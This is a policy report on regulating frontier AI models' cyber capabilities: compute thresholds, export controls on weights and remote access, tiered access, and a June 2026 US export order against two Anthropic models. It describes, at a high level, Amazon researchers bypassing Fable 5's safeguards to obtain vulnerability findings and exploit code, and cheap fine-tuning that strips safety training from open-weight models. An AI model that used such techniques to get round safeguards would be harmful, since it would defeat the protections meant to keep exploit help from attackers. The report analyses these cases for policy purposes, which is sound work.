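| Computing threshold for a model | 10²⁵ operations in training, as a presumption | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Who has the main duties | Any provider of such a model | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| Dangerous capabilities | Test the model, including by attacking it, then assess and mitigate the risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same |
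| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Removal required? | No | No | No |

The EU goes furthest because it requires providers to reduce the risk, not just describe their plans. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the nineteen other jurisdictions they studied legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps companies comply, lists filtered training data, refusal training, classifiers and gradual release as possible mitigations and leaves the choice to the developer.

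California requires developers to keep the promises in their own published frameworks. If a framework says that the company will add classifiers when a model reaches a certain level of skill at biology, the company has to add them. A company that promises little has few obligations under this rule, though it may damage its reputation. The version of the New York bill that the legislature passed in 2025 was stricter and would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would still have restricted only release, and a developer could have complied by adding good enough safeguards.

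California's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of the problem with exploits. It covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons if more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured, or if the damage could exceed $1 billion. It also covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but it seems not to cover a criminal who uses a model to write exploits and then runs the attack personally. Much like the export rules, the definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form.

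A safeguard bypass that a researcher reports before anyone uses it may not count as an incident. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and European reporting rules that found that neither requires near misses to be reported. Reports of these bypasses are the best evidence of whether safeguards are working, but a regulator may currently learn of them only if the developer volunteers them, as Anthropic has said it will.

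All of these laws let developers choose how to reduce a risk, but developers who publish a model's weights have fewer options, because few safeguards remain effective once others can download the model. If an open-weight model contains extensive knowledge of virology, its developer may find that filtering the training data is the only serious way left to reduce the risk. The European duty to mitigate would then come close to a duty to remove the capability, although the Act does not require removal.

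## Restricting who may obtain or use a model

An access rule limits who can become a customer, instead of trying to stop dangerous requests afterwards. How much it can achieve depends on whether the customer receives a copy of the weights or only uses the model remotely. American and Chinese officials have both drafted rules that are much stricter about copies than about remote use.

### Sending a copy of the weights abroad

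In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a new control list entry, ECCN 4E091, which applied worldwide to the weights of closed models (those whose weights aren't published) trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations. Later training such as fine-tuning counted toward the total, but collecting and preparing the data didn't.

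An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A developer running 30,000 of them at 40% of that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months.

The treatment of a model above the threshold depended on who received what:

| Recipient | Treatment under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| A company headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allied places, such as Japan or Germany, receives a copy | No license application, if it has the required security measures |
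| A company based in Brazil or China receives a copy | License required, and officials would normally refuse it |
| A foreign employee of an American company sees the weights at work | No license under this entry |
| A customer uses the model remotely | No new restriction |
| Anyone downloads published weights | No license under this entry |

Companies headquartered in allied countries could also keep copies in most other countries, but not in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS accepted that developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

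BIS was strict about copies because they spread easily. It reasoned that a terrorist group that got the weights once could keep all of the model's abilities permanently, and that nobody could easily stop further copying. Exporters using the exception for allied companies therefore had to make sure that the recipient, which alone could guard the weights after the transfer, had taken specified security measures. BIS gave companies until January 2026 to meet those conditions, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule.

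Because the rule exempted published weights, an American developer would have needed a license to send its weights privately to one hospital in Brazil, but not to post them for the whole world. BIS defended the exemption by saying that no published model was known to have reached the threshold. It also judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks, because small companies build products on them and independent researchers use them to study attacks and defenses. Developers kept the strongest weights private mostly because they did not want to give away an expensive product.

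A closed model was also exempt if its training had used less computing than a developer would need to match the best published model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". Developers could make this comparison themselves or ask the government. The reason for the exemption was that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download.

That works only if a model's danger rises in step with its general ability. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the testers gave the models 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. The entry would not have covered a closed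 model that only equalled Kimi K3 on general benchmarks but was far better at exploiting flaws.

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. This makes the comparison right for a rule about weights, because someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards too, but it doesn't describe what an ordinary customer gets.

### A control that nobody enforced

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

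The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster describes continuing uncertainty about which parts were still valid. The rule on remote access to chips that took effect on November 19, 2026 removed most of it, including 4E091, so the American control list no longer has an entry written for AI model weights. The government can still restrict a particular company's models by sending the company an is-informed letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

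### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

The idea behind the threshold survives in the Californian, New York and European laws. For an ordinary language model, a common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations. Developers set the compute budget before training starts, so they know by then whether a rule based on compute will apply to them. Poor test results also can't conceal how much compute was used to train a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

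A fixed computing threshold goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the price of using a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in under two years. That is the price of running a model, not of training one, and cheaper hardware explains some of the drop. If the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halved every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ two years later. That is a quarter of the threshold, and the model would be just as good at writing exploits.

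Small amounts of further training can also matter. The 2025 rule let companies train a published model further without bringing it under the entry, provided the extra training stayed within a limit. The limit was at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and higher once the best published models had taken enough computation to train. By the formula above, O'Brien's team used about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of that limit, when they retrained a model to try to restore its hazardous-biology knowledge. Removing a model's refusals takes even less training. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers did it with ten examples, for under $0.20.

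Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, suggest using compute only as a floor. A very large training run would put a model in a stricter category, but a small one wouldn't prove that the model was safe. Tests of dangerous capabilities would matter most in deciding which models need the tightest restrictions. Setting a floor seems the best use of a compute threshold. A regulator can easily use it to identify which developers should have to test their models, but it is too crude for deciding which customers may have access to them.

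### Is using a model on someone else's server an export?

If a payroll company in São Paulo sends its code to an American model running in Virginia and gets back a repaired version, the model's weights stay in Virginia. BIS has long held that this isn't an export of software, although it developed that view for ordinary cloud computing.

In a letter answering a company's question about cloud services, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) wrote that providing computing power wasn't subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider ships nothing to the user. The provider therefore didn't have to ask about customers' nationality. It still needed a license to knowingly support weapons programs, and sending a customer non-public software or manuals could be an export.

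The letter left nobody responsible for some exports of data. If a foreign customer used an American cloud to produce data and sent it abroad, the customer would benefit but couldn't be the "exporter", because an exporter has to be in the United States. BIS said the cloud provider normally wouldn't be the exporter either.

BIS also decided that one restriction didn't apply where cloud providers couldn't comply with it. Under a license exception, nationals of five countries couldn't use certain exported computers. But in a cloud, many machines share the work, and the provider may be unable to tell which of them served which customer.

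According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a 2011 opinion extended the same reasoning to staff, so cloud providers didn't need deemed-export licenses for foreign administrators who maintained their systems. The firm warns that these opinions represent only BIS's position, and that the Treasury Department might still restrict services to embargoed countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with customers who use a program on a server instead of downloading it. Some foreign governments could use restricted encryption software on an American server without a license, although sending them a copy would have required one. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, wrote that the opinion completed the guidance for companies selling software over the internet.

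These opinions only partly fit AI. In 2009, BIS was told that the provider couldn't see what its customers were running, whereas the developer of a remote model receives every request and its model writes every answer. The 2014 letter also noted that there "may be export of technology" even without an export of software. That leaves open the argument in Just Security that an answer containing a missile design is itself an export. The opinions are good authority that the São Paulo company hasn't received the weights, but they don't settle whether the answer it received contains something controlled.

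The November 2026 rule narrows the old position, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The rule regulates the chips rather than the remote session. Its license requirement covers data centers that serve companies from China and other listed countries. It applies when exporters know that a center will supply those companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting work among sites. Data centers that already provide such services have 90 days to get a license.

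This is aimed at companies that rent enough computing power to develop or run their own models. It doesn't treat every query to an American model as an export.

The Remote Access Security Act would go further by extending export controls to a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network. Foreign entities would need a license from BIS for such access, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it was still listed in August on PolicySoup's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*.

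Even if the bill became law, it would cover only models that are controlled items, and the entry for model weights no longer exists. BIS would have to write a new entry or use another control. The developer would also have to find out which of its users were foreign persons, which cloud providers did not have to do under the 2009 opinion.

Two members of Congress proposed a lighter measure in June 2026. Their Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Companies can base these reports on information they already have, such as a small new customer suddenly renting thousands of chips. But a company may prefer not to investigate a customer it profits from.

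In October 2026, China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies that make much the same distinction as the AI Diffusion Rule did. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public is exempt. A Chinese developer could therefore need permission to install a restricted model on a server in Brazil but not to answer a Brazilian customer's questions from Shanghai. Officials can enforce this fairly easily because a developer knows where it has put its weights, even when it doesn't know who is using the model.

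### Tiered access

Developers already limit remote use themselves. Anthropic reserves Mythos 5 for vetted partners through a program called Project Glasswing. OpenAI also gives vetted users special access for cybersecurity work, and it released GPT-5.6 in stages at the government's request.

A staged release helps defenders only if early users spend the extra time finding flaws and getting them fixed. Suppose they find 1,000 serious flaws and software makers fix 600 of them before the general release. Attackers who get the model after that can still find the other 400, and they can exploit any of the 600 on machines whose owners haven't installed the fixes. A staged release also lets the developer watch for attempts to get past the safeguards while there are few accounts to monitor.

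Toh and Jain propose a public system to replace the developers' own arrangements. It has three tiers:

- **Learning:** systems with deliberately limited abilities, which anyone could use anonymously and download.
- **Exploration:** more capable systems for research and business, with registration, identity checks and records of use that increase with the system's abilities.
- **Frontier:** the most capable systems, open only to vetted organizations and never published.

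An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would set the boundaries between tiers. It would assess a system's capability, how independently it acts, the field it serves, its purpose and its safety record. The system would be placed in the highest tier indicated by any of these factors, so a developer couldn't get a powerful model into the learning tier by calling it educational. This avoids the weakness of the primary-function test for encryption.

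The frontier tier would probably be too broad. Toh and Jain would push a system toward that tier if it works for long periods with authority to act outside its own program, which is how many companies now use coding agents. The payroll company might have to go through the same vetting as a power-grid operator to get its software repaired. Anthropic's arrangement is easier on ordinary customers because it sorts people by whether they need the blocked abilities. The payroll engineers can use the strong model for everything else.

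### What the checks can show

Before giving applicants wider access, a developer can check their identity, workplace, intended use and nationality.

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A real person is behind the account, and police could find them later | Whether that person is honest, or whether someone else is now using the login |
| Organization | The employer exists and does security work | Whether every employee with access is trustworthy |
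| Purpose | What the applicant says they will do, and sometimes whether they control the system they want to test | What they will do with an exploit afterwards |
| Nationality | Which country issued the passport | Whom the person works for in secret, or who else will read the answers |

For exploits, the customer's purpose matters most, and a developer can check part of it. Before the model tests a website, the developer could ask the customer to put a particular file on the site, which normally only someone who controls the site can do. This check doesn't work for source code that the customer pastes into a request, because anyone can copy code. It also doesn't help with widely used software, because a flaw that a bank finds in its own web server may exist in a million other servers.

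Nationality matters mainly because export law depends on it. It has little to do with whether someone will misuse a model, as the criminal in Ohio shows. An internet address is weak evidence even of location, since people can route their traffic through another country. Passport checks are better, but they would drive away customers, and the developer would have to store the documents safely.

Vetting an organization also doesn't protect its passwords. If 50 partners each give 200 employees a login, 10,000 people have access to the full model. If criminals steal one login in a thousand each year, they get ten a year. The developer can require physical security keys, accept connections only from the partners' own networks, and close a stolen account once it notices the theft. It can't do any of this with a stolen copy of the weights, so the case for vetting is much stronger when partners use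 the model remotely.

### Defenders who are left out

The people with the best claim to a model with strong cybersecurity capabilities may find it hardest to pass the checks. A large bank has lawyers and a security department to handle the application, while a volunteer who maintains a free program that many of the world's servers depend on may have no employer to name. A developer could accept other evidence from the volunteer, such as years of public contributions to the program, but its staff would have to review that evidence individually.

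Countries without a leading AI developer have a similar problem. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the strongest models is becoming part of national defense, but that another state can still withdraw it within days. When Anthropic switched off its two models in June 2026, users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. Attacks are also getting cheaper. The article cites British government tests of an attack on a simulated company network. Within eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. A full attempt cost about £65.

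Their own evidence also suggests that the danger isn't immediate. Most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings like unpatched software and default passwords, which a hospital can fix without the best model. For the longer term, they recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access, share computing facilities within a region and keep open-weight models as a fallback. A guarantee from the developer alone would offer little protection, since the developer can't refuse a government order. The guarantee would also have to bind the government that can order the cutoff.

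Access rules also give power to whoever runs them. A developer that picks its partners decides which companies are first to learn about flaws in their own products, and it has a commercial reason to favor big customers. Toh and Jain would have public bodies choose instead, since they have no sales to protect. But a government could use access as a bargaining tool in an unrelated trade dispute. Whoever vets applicants should have to publish the criteria, decide within a deadline, give reasons for refusing and let applicants appeal to someone else.

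### When similar weights are public

Restricting access to a model doesn't stop an attacker who can download an equally good one. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. An attacker who runs such a model doesn't need an account that a provider could close, or have to convince anyone that their purpose is honest.

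Open-weight models haven't yet caught up with the strongest closed models at the most dangerous tasks. In the July tests, Kimi K3 scored 32% on the exploit benchmark, against 24% for the best earlier open-weight model, but never ran code of its choice. The strongest closed models completed a full intrusion into a simulated company network in six or seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 did so in one, which is enough to trouble a badly defended company. The restrictions on Mythos 5 therefore still keep some capabilities from attackers, though probably not for long.

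Restricting a model for nine months can still do some good if it lets software makers fix thousands of flaws, even though the rule becomes useless in the tenth month. The rule should then end, because it would burden only people who obey it. Officials could review the restriction whenever someone publishes a strong new model. They should compare how well the two models develop exploits, not how they score on general benchmarks, which the 2025 rule used.

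In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes argues more broadly that if governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, people will keep using capable models through unapproved tools, foreign suppliers or smuggled chips, where officials can see less. Poorer countries would suffer most, because they can't train large models themselves, and downloading and adapting a finished model is often their only way to run one under their own control. Gomes cites a study finding that only 30 countries host public cloud centers with the chips needed for AI.

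Some evidence suggests that restrictions push use out of sight, but most of it concerns other kinds of restrictions. Gomes points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about seven months, and to a survey in which 69% of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. The smugglers evaded hardware controls, and the employees broke company policy, perhaps often just to save time. Neither case shows how many attackers would still get a dangerous model if its developer kept the weights private, and some would presumably have to settle for a weaker one.

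Gomes also argues that keeping weights private doesn't address the real weakness, because researchers have removed safeguards from closed models too, through the developers' own fine-tuning services. Toh and Jain reply convincingly that a developer running such a service can notice the attempt, disable the altered model and close the account, but can do none of this once the weights are on someone else's computer.

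Gomes prefers to leave the weights open and put the controls in the chips instead. A chip could produce a signed record of what it was running and limit large jobs that nobody had approved. An international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's would oversee the system. Gomes acknowledges difficulties with older chips, the scale of the task and civil liberties.

This might work for large training runs, which need thousands of new chips in one place. It would do much less to restrict the use of existing models. Gomes stresses that compressed models now run on consumer hardware, and a great many existing computers lack such chips. A chip could also verify only which model was running, not whether the person asking for an exploit had permission to test the system.

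## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign person use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a license. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off worldwide. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, after Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards. No government had used export controls this way before, and the episode is the best evidence so far of what happens when officials hastily apply them to a general-purpose model.

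### From voluntary review to shutdown

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of the strongest models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of cyber skill to decide which models the review covered. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and officials would help choose those partners. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the president had dropped a planned 90-day review after industry leaders objected that it would slow American developers relative to China.

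Anthropic released both models on June 9, before the voluntary review existed. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that a person close to the company had told Reuters the government had approved the release.

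Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that ended with a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

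The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Lutnick required a license before any export or transfer of either model, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Anthropic disabled both models within hours but kept its others running.

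That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

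On June 26, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a license. The exemption covered a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies benefited. Fable stayed blocked until Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

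### A private letter in place of a published rule

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company immediately, without a public rule or comment period. BIS has regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters are confidential and often come before a broader public restriction. The 2025 halt to Nvidia's H20 sales began with such a letter.

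A chip maker can obey such a letter quite easily, because it has the buyer's name on the order and can cancel the shipment. The letter to Anthropic was harder to obey because it covered nearly everyone outside the United States and many people inside it, and the company had never needed to ask users their nationality.

The letter also went through less review than a license application would, so the Commerce Department could block Anthropic's customers more easily than it could have approved one of them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter and didn't have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments do review license applications.

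### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis.

Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A model that outperforms most human experts at exploiting software could well be such a technology in the ordinary sense of the word, but the legal definition covers only information necessary for some other item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter didn't identify that item. Lutnick could perhaps have named the hacking tools in entry 4D004, but he would have had to explain why a model that mostly does other work is "necessary" for them.

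The four members of Congress also read another part of section 4817 as requiring consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler's answer was about is-informed letters in general, so it doesn't settle whether this statute required more. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power before, so there was no earlier practice to compare this with.

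Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for this concern. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* relayed a report linking the order to suspected access from China, which would fit the provision better than a bypass that Amazon found. But the order applied equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Russian intelligence officer, and Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

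If the risk of diversion justifies covering every foreigner, it also justifies covering every user, regardless of nationality. The government could fairly reply that diversion normally happens through someone else, so a rule that covered only Chinese users would be easy to evade. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account under a Canadian name, for example. But the officer could also use an American name or pay an American to type the requests, and the R Street Institute notes that nothing in the order stopped Americans from forwarding Fable's answers abroad.

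Both grounds also depend on treating remote use as an export, which contradicts BIS's opinions on cloud computing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines this issue for foreigners in the United States, where the EAR control a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release because it reveals nothing about the technology, and Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights.

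The EAR's deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the compiled form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government might argue that users can still copy much of the model's ability through distillation, but it would be odd to treat that possibility more strictly than the possibility of reconstructing source code.

The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since giving them access probably is a release. But these employees had little to do with the bypass, and Rozenshtein (2026) warns in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the order might have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix it.

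Rozenshtein also considers treating a dangerous answer as the export. This theory would avoid the question of release, but it would justify controls only on particular answers, whereas Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, including their use for translation and payroll.

### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side in an account that Rozenshtein summarizes. He said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

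Other sources support some of this. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but that doesn't mean he refused to repair it. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the administration had contacted the company that Friday, the day of the letter. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had only hours to fix a problem that later took it about two weeks.

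Anthropic said the bypass essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws, as the payroll engineer routinely does. The flaws it found were minor and already known. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. The company also tested eight other models on the one exploit demonstration, and all eight could produce it, including the much older Claude Haiku 4.5.

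These tests are good evidence that Fable's answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't already get. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but Amazon and the government had the report and could repeat the tests. The tests are weaker evidence about how dangerous the technique was. Fable is far stronger than the eight other models on difficult targets, so the same wording might have drawn answers from it on those targets that the others couldn't match. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability. But its first statement mentioned only finding flaws, and it didn't disclose the exploit code until June 30.

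The most awkward evidence for the government is Anthropic's report that the government's own testers, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler told Congress that this center assesses models for the department, and that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. Both accounts could be true if the center thought the safeguards were strong but officials still considered the remaining risk too high, though outsiders can't check this without the evaluation.

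### What ended the order

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the few cases that get through, it says, the answers may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also made four commitments to the government:

- Officials will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test both.
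- The company will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will supply staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work toward a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Lutnick said BIS had evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

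The classifier alone is a weak explanation. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and an attacker can look for another. Anthropic also sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's own tests. Someone repeating Amazon's exact requests might therefore get much the same help as before. The classifier is useful mainly if the technique would have worked on harder targets, where Fable's extra skill matters. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, in which case the classifier fixed a small problem and somewhat inconvenienced ordinary programmers. If Sacks was right to disagree, blocking one technique did little to fix the problem.

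The promise of early access probably mattered more, because it lets officials search for the next bypass before the public gets the model.

### An access rule used to repair a safeguard

The government restricted access after a non-use safeguard failed, and lifted the restriction when the developer offered a better safeguard. None of the published commitments concern nationality. Foreign users regained access to Fable on the same terms as Americans, although the legal reason for blocking it had been a risk from foreign users.

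The June 12 letter placed the duty on the right company, but Anthropic had no way to exclude only foreign nationals. The R Street Institute points out that even a reliable location check wouldn't have identified a foreign engineer sitting in the San Francisco office. Anthropic could comply only by excluding everyone, so the order in effect banned the models. A later order might work differently, because Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer.

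The June 26 exemption was much better designed. It named organizations, and Anthropic can check which organization holds an account. It also allowed access for those organizations' foreign employees, so Anthropic didn't have to check users' nationality. This helps explain why Mythos, the edition with fewer safeguards, came back first. Mythos relies on vetting its users, which Amazon's discovery gave no reason to doubt, while Fable is open to the public and relies on the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed.

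Officials could have started by telling Anthropic to send all code-review requests to a weaker model until it repaired the bypass. Anthropic already had a way to do this for risky requests. The payroll engineers would have had a worse assistant for two weeks, and people translating contracts would probably have noticed no change. The classifiers would still have missed some requests, but Anthropic could have complied within days without cutting off anyone's access.

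### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the US government in federal court in Washington. The company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its product (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction to block its enforcement (The Next Web, 2026).

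Legion argued that no statute gave the government this power. It relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Rasser notes that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision against the administration's emergency tariffs. Legion also cited a law that protects "informational materials" from the president's emergency economic powers. That argument was less direct because Lutnick had relied on export control law instead of those powers, but it would have mattered more if the government had changed its legal grounds in court.

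Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The court therefore never decided whether remote access to a model is an export. Anthropic didn't sue, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also do better by negotiating. Negotiating makes sense for a company losing customers every day, but it lets the government keep using the power without a court reviewing it.

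### Fast powers and their critics

The case for a fast emergency power is strong. If someone finds a universal jailbreak for a model with Fable's abilities, attackers could use it the same day, while a public rulemaking could take months. Officials may also need to keep details of the jailbreak secret. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and Amodei had called for such a power in an essay a few days before the letter arrived.

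Officials can reasonably order a shutdown on thin evidence, but they need better evidence to extend it because the cost to customers grows each day. Suppose a worldwide shutdown costs customers $20 million a day, and officials see a 10% chance that leaving the model on would lead to $1 billion in damage. A three-day shutdown to check the claim costs $60 million, which is less than the expected damage of $100 million. An 18-day shutdown costs $360 million, so officials would need to put the chance of that damage above 36%.

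The critics mostly object to how the government used its power. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that people should be able to learn the rules and adjust to them before officials enforce them, and that officials should act only where they have clear authority and should treat similar cases alike. On the first point, the public learned of the order from Anthropic, not the government. Officials may protect against attackers by keeping the details of a jailbreak secret, but that doesn't justify withholding them from the developer that has to fix it.

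Cato and the R Street Institute complain that the government took no action against comparable models such as GPT-5.5. This objection is less convincing than their others. GPT-5.5 could do what Fable did in Amazon's report, but officials could reasonably worry more about a bypass of safeguards when the model behind them is much stronger. But the government didn't publicly make that case, and the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic gave people grounds to suspect favoritism.

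R Street also says the export order amounted to the mandatory clearance that the June 2 executive order had ruled out. But the executive order states only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, which leaves other laws untouched. A stronger, practical criticism is that Anthropic had let the government test Fable before release and still lost the right to offer it three days after release. In July, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary path. OpenAI seems to have understood this already. On June 26, at the administration's request, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

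Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible and the facts murky, and concludes that Congress should set the standards and the process. Rasser offers the most detailed plan. An independent agency would review strong models for 30 days before release. If someone reported an acute threat later, the agency would check the claim within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to publish written findings within 30 days, and orders would lapse if it missed a deadline. The remedy would depend on what the agency found:

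| Finding | Remedy in Rasser's plan |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help for misuse | Conditional release, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes |
| An acute national security threat | An emergency order and a classified review |

Anthropic would have put Amazon's discovery in the first row, and Sacks would have put it in one of the last two. The plan therefore depends on an evaluator that both sides trust and that has enough staff to work quickly. Rasser says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has about 30 employees and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. A properly equipped center would cost $84 million a year, by one estimate.

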